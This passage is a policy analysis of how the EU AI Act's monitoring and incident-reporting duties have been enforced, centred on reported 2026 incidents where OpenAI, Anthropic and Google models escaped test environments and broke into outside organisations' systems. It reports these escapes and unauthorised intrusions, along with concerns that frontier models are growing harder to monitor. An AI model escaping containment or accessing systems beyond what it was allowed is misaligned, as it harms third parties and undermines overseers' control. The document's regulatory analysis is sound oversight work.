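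Article 53 already provides part of a solution by requiring providers to keep their documentation up to date so that downstream providers understand the model's limitations. A provider that learns of a serious fault should arguably add it to the documentation. Downstream providers who request the documentation should normally receive it within 14 days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the Code's transparency chapter. But they have to request it, and the provider has no duty to look for new faults.

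According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of ordinary models may voluntarily sign the safety chapter and specify which of their models it will cover. Few companies have an obvious reason to take on that much work.

Extending Article 55 to every provider would be excessive, since a small developer would need outside evaluators and a full risk assessment for a model that may have few users. A narrower duty would fix most of the problem in the companion chatbot example. The law could require providers that host their own models to accept reports of serious harm, investigate them and warn other customers about shared faults. Meyers and colleagues also suggest a common system for sharing incident reports across industries, with standard forms and protection for trade secrets. It could also cover downloadable models, because companies that use them could report faults even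 when the developer cannot see how people use its model.

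## Have the monitoring duties worked since enforcement began?

The Commission has been able to enforce the monitoring duties only since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. In the two weeks before that date, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had broken into other organisations' systems. Loss of control and cyber offence are among the Code of Practice's mandatory risks, so the incidents are an early test of the duties. Four months later, the Commission has questioned both companies but has taken no stronger measure against them in public.

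### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office can start by asking a provider for documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it. It can then request corrective measures, such as new safeguards. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

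According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a provider that ignores the first request gets a second one before it risks a fine for not responding. Article 101 of the Act also allows fines for misleading answers, so a formal request puts more pressure on a company than an informal conversation does.

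Experts disagree about whether the AI Office can take a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that it cannot, and that fines are the most it can impose. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the Office can ask providers to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall it. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the Office has these powers.

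Article 93 of the Act supports Benifei, because it lists all three measures. But Scannell's practical point still has some force, because the Commission *requests* the measure, and if the provider refuses, the main sanction is a fine. Scannell also doubts that a restriction would matter if the model remained available on the internet. That is a problem for models that anyone can download, but less of one for models that run only on their provider's computers.

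Withdrawal would have done little about the summer incidents, partly because at least one of the models involved was unreleased. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they could require, and suggests cutting a model off from the internet until its provider has dealt with the safety problem. This would reduce the chance of another escape much more directly than a ban on sales.

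An alert from the Scientific Panel of independent experts can also lead the AI Office to evaluate a model. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A simple majority can approve an alert, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office headed each one "Simple request for information" but asked for more than that heading suggests. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's approach before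 August as very cooperative. He thinks the requests mean that the office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. These questions follow the safety chapter closely, but they concern companies' procedures, and a company can describe a good procedure that it does not use.

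Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. This may be a sensible use of limited staff, but outsiders cannot tell whether a provider without a request has satisfied the Commission or is still negotiating with it.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions. MLex gives the same figure for all the requests combined, so it is unclear how many providers had to answer questions about systemic risk. Probably far fewer did, because few companies have a model in the upper level.

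Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests a necessary first step but "not enough to enforce the AI Act", according to Soares. It would be unreasonable to expect much more after three weeks. The requests show that the Commission was willing to use its new powers quickly. Because it has not published the answers, the requests do not show whether the companies carry out the monitoring the Act requires.

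### The incidents and who reported them

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Other cases became public over the following weeks.

| Incident | When it became public | What the Commission is known to have received |
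|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages | By September | No report |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | 16 July, with OpenAI's role known from 21 July | Notice from OpenAI before the incident became public |
| Claude entered three organisations' systems | Late July | Notice from Anthropic before the incident became public |
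| OpenAI models targeted a German website | Around the start of September | Unknown |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | 18 September | Unknown |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was behind it, and said it had told law enforcement. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) dates the break-in to the week before OpenAI's announcement.

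On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. The quotation appears in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a weaker source than the others, but it is consistent with Euractiv's report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The official gave no dates, so "before they become public" could mean before Hugging Face's announcement or only before OpenAI's.

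Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Outsiders can't check whether each company met the deadline without knowing when it found out and when it told the AI Office. The Commission could publish both dates without revealing technical secrets.

The RubyGems incident is worse evidence for the reporting duty. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted receiving no report from OpenAI about it, although the Act required one. OpenAI therefore appears to have reported a break-in that the victim had already noticed, or was about to announce, but not an earlier escape that had attracted less attention. OpenAI may have believed in good faith that the earlier incident was too minor to count as serious, or that the Act did not cover models in testing. But if a provider reports only the incidents that are likely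 to come out anyway, the regulator learns little that it would not have learned otherwise.

Providers must report incidents to the Commission and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but they need not inform Parliament or the public. Lawmakers outside the Commission therefore had to rely largely on what the companies published, including OpenAI's online account. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a comment from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, objects that almost everything known about the incident comes from the company responsible for it.

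That is slightly unfair, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. But it could describe only what happened on its own systems, and it did not know which model had attacked it or what had gone wrong in the test. Küsters makes the same criticism more carefully in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the German think tank cep. He credits both companies for their openness but considers voluntary disclosure a weak basis for security. OpenAI explained much of the case in a talk at a security conference, and he warns that the public may learn about the next incident only if a company again chooses to talk about it.

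### Does the Act cover models in testing?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before companies place them on the market or put them into service. Küsters concludes that the exemption covers the Hugging Face incident because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He adds that the Article 55 reporting duty applies to models on the market. On this view, OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the AI Office anything, and there is no clear channel for reporting such incidents.

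The Commission disagrees and has given two different reasons. It told MLex that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. It told Soares that providers' duties apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The first reason stretches the meaning of "market", and although the second avoids that problem, the Commission would still need to explain why Article 2(8) exists.

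The Act gives the second reason some support. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission about a model can arise before training ends. Neither rule would make much sense if the Act applied only after release.

One way to reconcile these rules is to distinguish the test from the provider's general duty. Article 2(8) would let the company run the test as it likes, but by the time it released the model, it would have to show that it had managed the risks of developing it. The escape could then be evidence of poor risk management. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter made a similar argument to Bloomberg, saying that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But under this approach, a model that never goes on sale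 may never be reviewed.

Another argument is that Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. Sceptics can argue that a test stops being internal as soon as the model attacks someone else's server. Uuk told MLex that the Act should not be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts to operate in the real world. The Act's purpose supports him, but its wording supports him less. Article 3 defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which the provider runs to gather data, and an accidental break-in hardly fits that definition.

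The simplest argument for applying the Act concerns only one of the models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that OpenAI confirmed two models were involved, including its flagship, Sol. European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that this model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released in Europe. If it was on sale when the test took place, the exemption for activity before release does not obviously apply to it, and the Commission would not have to treat an internal test as placing a model on the market. OpenAI could still argue that the test used an experimental version of Sol, or that the unreleased model did the damage. Accounts that mention only unreleased models omit this argument.

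Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify its reading soon. He told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He is right, because a company has to decide within days whether to report an incident and can't use a rule if it learns only from a later investigation whether the rule applied.

### When a company uses its own model

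Engineers at an AI company may use a new model extensively to write code or run experiments while the public still has an older version. Researchers call this internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines whether the Act covers it. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour. His paper predates the summer incidents.

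He finds four routes by which the Act could cover internal use of an AI system:

- **Putting into service.** The Act covers a provider that does this in the EU, and the definition includes supplying a system "for own use".
- **Placing on the market.** The definition covers supply for use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even without payment. EU guidance on product law interprets commercial activity broadly, as supply in a business-related context.
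- **Deployment in the EU.** A company whose European staff use its internal coding assistant could count as a deployer.
- **Output used in the EU.** The Act can also apply to a system that runs abroad. An American laboratory might have an AI system produce research at home and send the results to its engineers in Paris.

The second route is the least natural, as Pistillo admits, because few people would describe giving employees a tool as placing it on a market. However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

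The main difficulty is that all four routes start with AI *systems*, whereas the systemic-risk duties concern *models*. Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the market, but does not mention putting them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

Pistillo answers this with recital 97. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model usually needs to be part of a system before employees can do much with it, so most internal deployment would be covered. But the recital exempts providers from the duties for a model they use only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.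 A laboratory could claim this exception for a model used as a research assistant, though less easily if the model helps build the next product or accesses other people's personal data.

Article 2(6) separately exempts AI that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A laboratory might claim that this covers a model that helps design the next generation of models. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research without defining either. He borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats scientific research as work under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance per year. By analogy, a small model trained to study how deception arises would be exempt, but a model that speeds up commercial product development would not.

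The analogy is useful for clear cases, but AI research has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit. The requirement of controlled conditions is more promising, because a company whose model has just entered someone else's network would struggle to argue that its experiment was under control.

Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers internal deployment, except for purely scientific research, but does not cover research and testing before internal deployment. His reading is therefore narrower than the Commission's on the point most relevant to the summer incidents. The table compares the main positions on three kinds of model that might escape from a test.

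| Model that escapes | Broad reading of the testing exemption | Pistillo's reading | Commission's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased and so far only tested | Exempt | Arguably exempt | Possibly covered |
| Unreleased, but employees already use it for their work | Exempt | Arguably covered, unless solely for scientific research | Possibly covered |
| Already on sale in the EU | Covered | Covered | Covered |

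Whether OpenAI's unreleased model was covered may therefore depend on whether its employees were already using it for other work, which outsiders do not know. Coverage also depends on location, and Pistillo notes that it is unclear how authorities will interpret "in the Union" in the relevant definitions. If a laboratory let only its American staff use a model and kept the results in America, most of his routes to coverage would fail, even if the model later attacked a European website.

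### A new exclusion for the most capable models?

The exclusions that lawmakers debated in 2021 and 2022 depended on how a general-purpose system might be used, whereas the testing exemption depends on when an activity takes place. The exemption covers both narrow AI and general-purpose models but affects them differently. A tool for reading X-rays can do little harm to strangers before a hospital has it, but a general-purpose model with internet access can break into a company's computer systems while its developer is still deciding whether to sell it.

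The exemption also matters most for the strongest models. Pistillo cites research suggesting that the models companies use internally are often the most capable in existence, and mentions that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. If the Act did not cover internal general-purpose models, he argues, it could still apply to companies' internal systems built on narrower and usually less dangerous models, making the law stricter where the risk is lower.

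In one respect, this exclusion is less serious than the disclaimer in the Council's 2022 text, which would have let developers sell a model widely and still avoid duties by forbidding high-risk uses. A developer cannot keep relying on the testing exemption for a model it sells in the EU, so delaying the duties means giving up European sales of that model in the meantime. A laboratory might accept that if it gains more from using the model to develop the next one than from selling it.

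There are good reasons to exempt testing. A university group could not afford to follow the rules for a commercial release in every experiment, and companies might test less if each alarming result created new legal obligations. Tests are meant to bring out dangerous behaviour, so finding a lot of it may mean that a company is testing well.

But these reasons do not justify failing to report a test that harms someone else. Küsters points to aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to tell the AI Office about any escape that reaches an outside system, whether or not the model is on sale. This duty would still leave researchers free to run experiments.

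Küsters suggests creating such a channel through the Code of Practice, through guidance on Article 55 or as a separate mechanism. The Code would be quickest but would cover only its signatories. Guidance could settle the matter only if the Commission's reading of the Act is correct, because guidance cannot create a duty that the law excludes. If the broad reading of Article 2(8) is right, Parliament and the Council would have to change the law, as Lagodinsky accepts.

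### Staff and proof

The AI Office had more than 140 employees in June 2026, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, citing Virkkunen's answer to a member of Parliament. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A month later, Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The two figures may refer to slightly different groups, but both are far below the 100 safety staff that the drafters of the Code's safety chapter wanted.

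Forty people might be enough if only 5 to 15 companies have models with systemic risk, as the drafters assumed, because that would mean roughly three to eight people for each provider. However, the same people may have to read reports, run tests, follow up on incidents and prepare cases that can withstand a legal challenge. More companies will also cross the compute threshold if it stays where it is. ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and the Scientific Panel can help, but the panel's members have other jobs.

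Hiring more staff would not be enough, because the AI Office relies largely on what providers declare about their own models. In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected to the most demanding duties depending on such declarations, in an open letter to the EU's heads of state and government in the European Council. Their supporters included two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, such as those about compute and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines or removal from the market where necessary.

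The AI Office can check a provider's published test results by repeating the test on the released model. It can start with the random samples in signatories' Model Reports. Compute is harder to verify, because investigators would need records of which chips a company used and for how long. Verifying that a company has reported every escape is hardest, because the evidence is on the company's own computers.

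The best evidence of unreported incidents may come from people. Hugging Face found the July break-in itself, and an employee might know about an escape that no victim noticed. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. These cost little compared with a team of inspectors, but they will work only if the office has time to follow up on the reports. There are no public figures on how many have come in.

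The Commission has not publicly answered the letter, which went to national leaders. It had already rejected the broader claim that the rules are too weak. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) paraphrases Virkkunen as saying on 9 October that they are perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Three days earlier, AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported the EU's argument that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans.

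This answers a different criticism from the one in the letter. A regulator can have adequate legal powers but lack the people or evidence to use them. Benifei, who believes the powers are sufficient, told Soares that the Commission must also give the AI Office political backing, resources and technical expertise. Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand access to models, which makes providers' declarations easier to check. It is not publicly known whether the AI Office has used that power on any model.

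### From questions to a possible investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents about the incidents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. This was more than two months after the Commission official confirmed that the Commission knew of the incidents.

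Virkkunen spoke to the Scientific Panel the same day. Constantin reports that she said the first topic of the AI Office's requests to advanced developers was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the panel held a special meeting that day about loss of control, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", but did not name the two companies.

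By late November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk reports that it also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question matters for the whole system of self-assessment, because if a company can no longer reliably tell what its model is doing, even an honest report may leave out the most important behaviour.

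If the Commission publishes the answers to its question about changed practices, they could provide the first evidence of whether the duties make models safer, but they would be hard to interpret. A company that has just broken into a stranger's network has strong reasons apart from the AI Act to improve its testing, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits. Better containment after July would therefore not prove that the Act was working. Reported incidents could also rise even if the duties were effective, because companies may be testing more capable models or disclosing more of what goes wrong.

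On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc. If the Commission goes ahead, it will have to decide which models were on the market, what the companies should have done to contain them, and whether the testing exemption applies. The timing is also a problem, because the known break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations Anthropic named took place before the Commission could impose fines. A failure to report would be easier to penalise if it continued after 2 August.

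If a case opened in December 2026 and moved at the pace of the Temu case under the DSA, the Commission would reach a decision in July 2028, which the companies could then challenge before the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission can request safeguards without first imposing a fine, so a specific requirement for how companies isolate models during tests would be a better sign of progress in the next few months than a fine.

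Even a successful case would test only part of the monitoring duty. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, and the victim has good reason to complain. A chatbot that gives voters a slanted account of an election leaves no such evidence, and the Commission has not announced any request about that kind of harm. Its August questions about how providers monitor the use of their models could cover such harm, but only if the AI Office asks providers to look beyond security.
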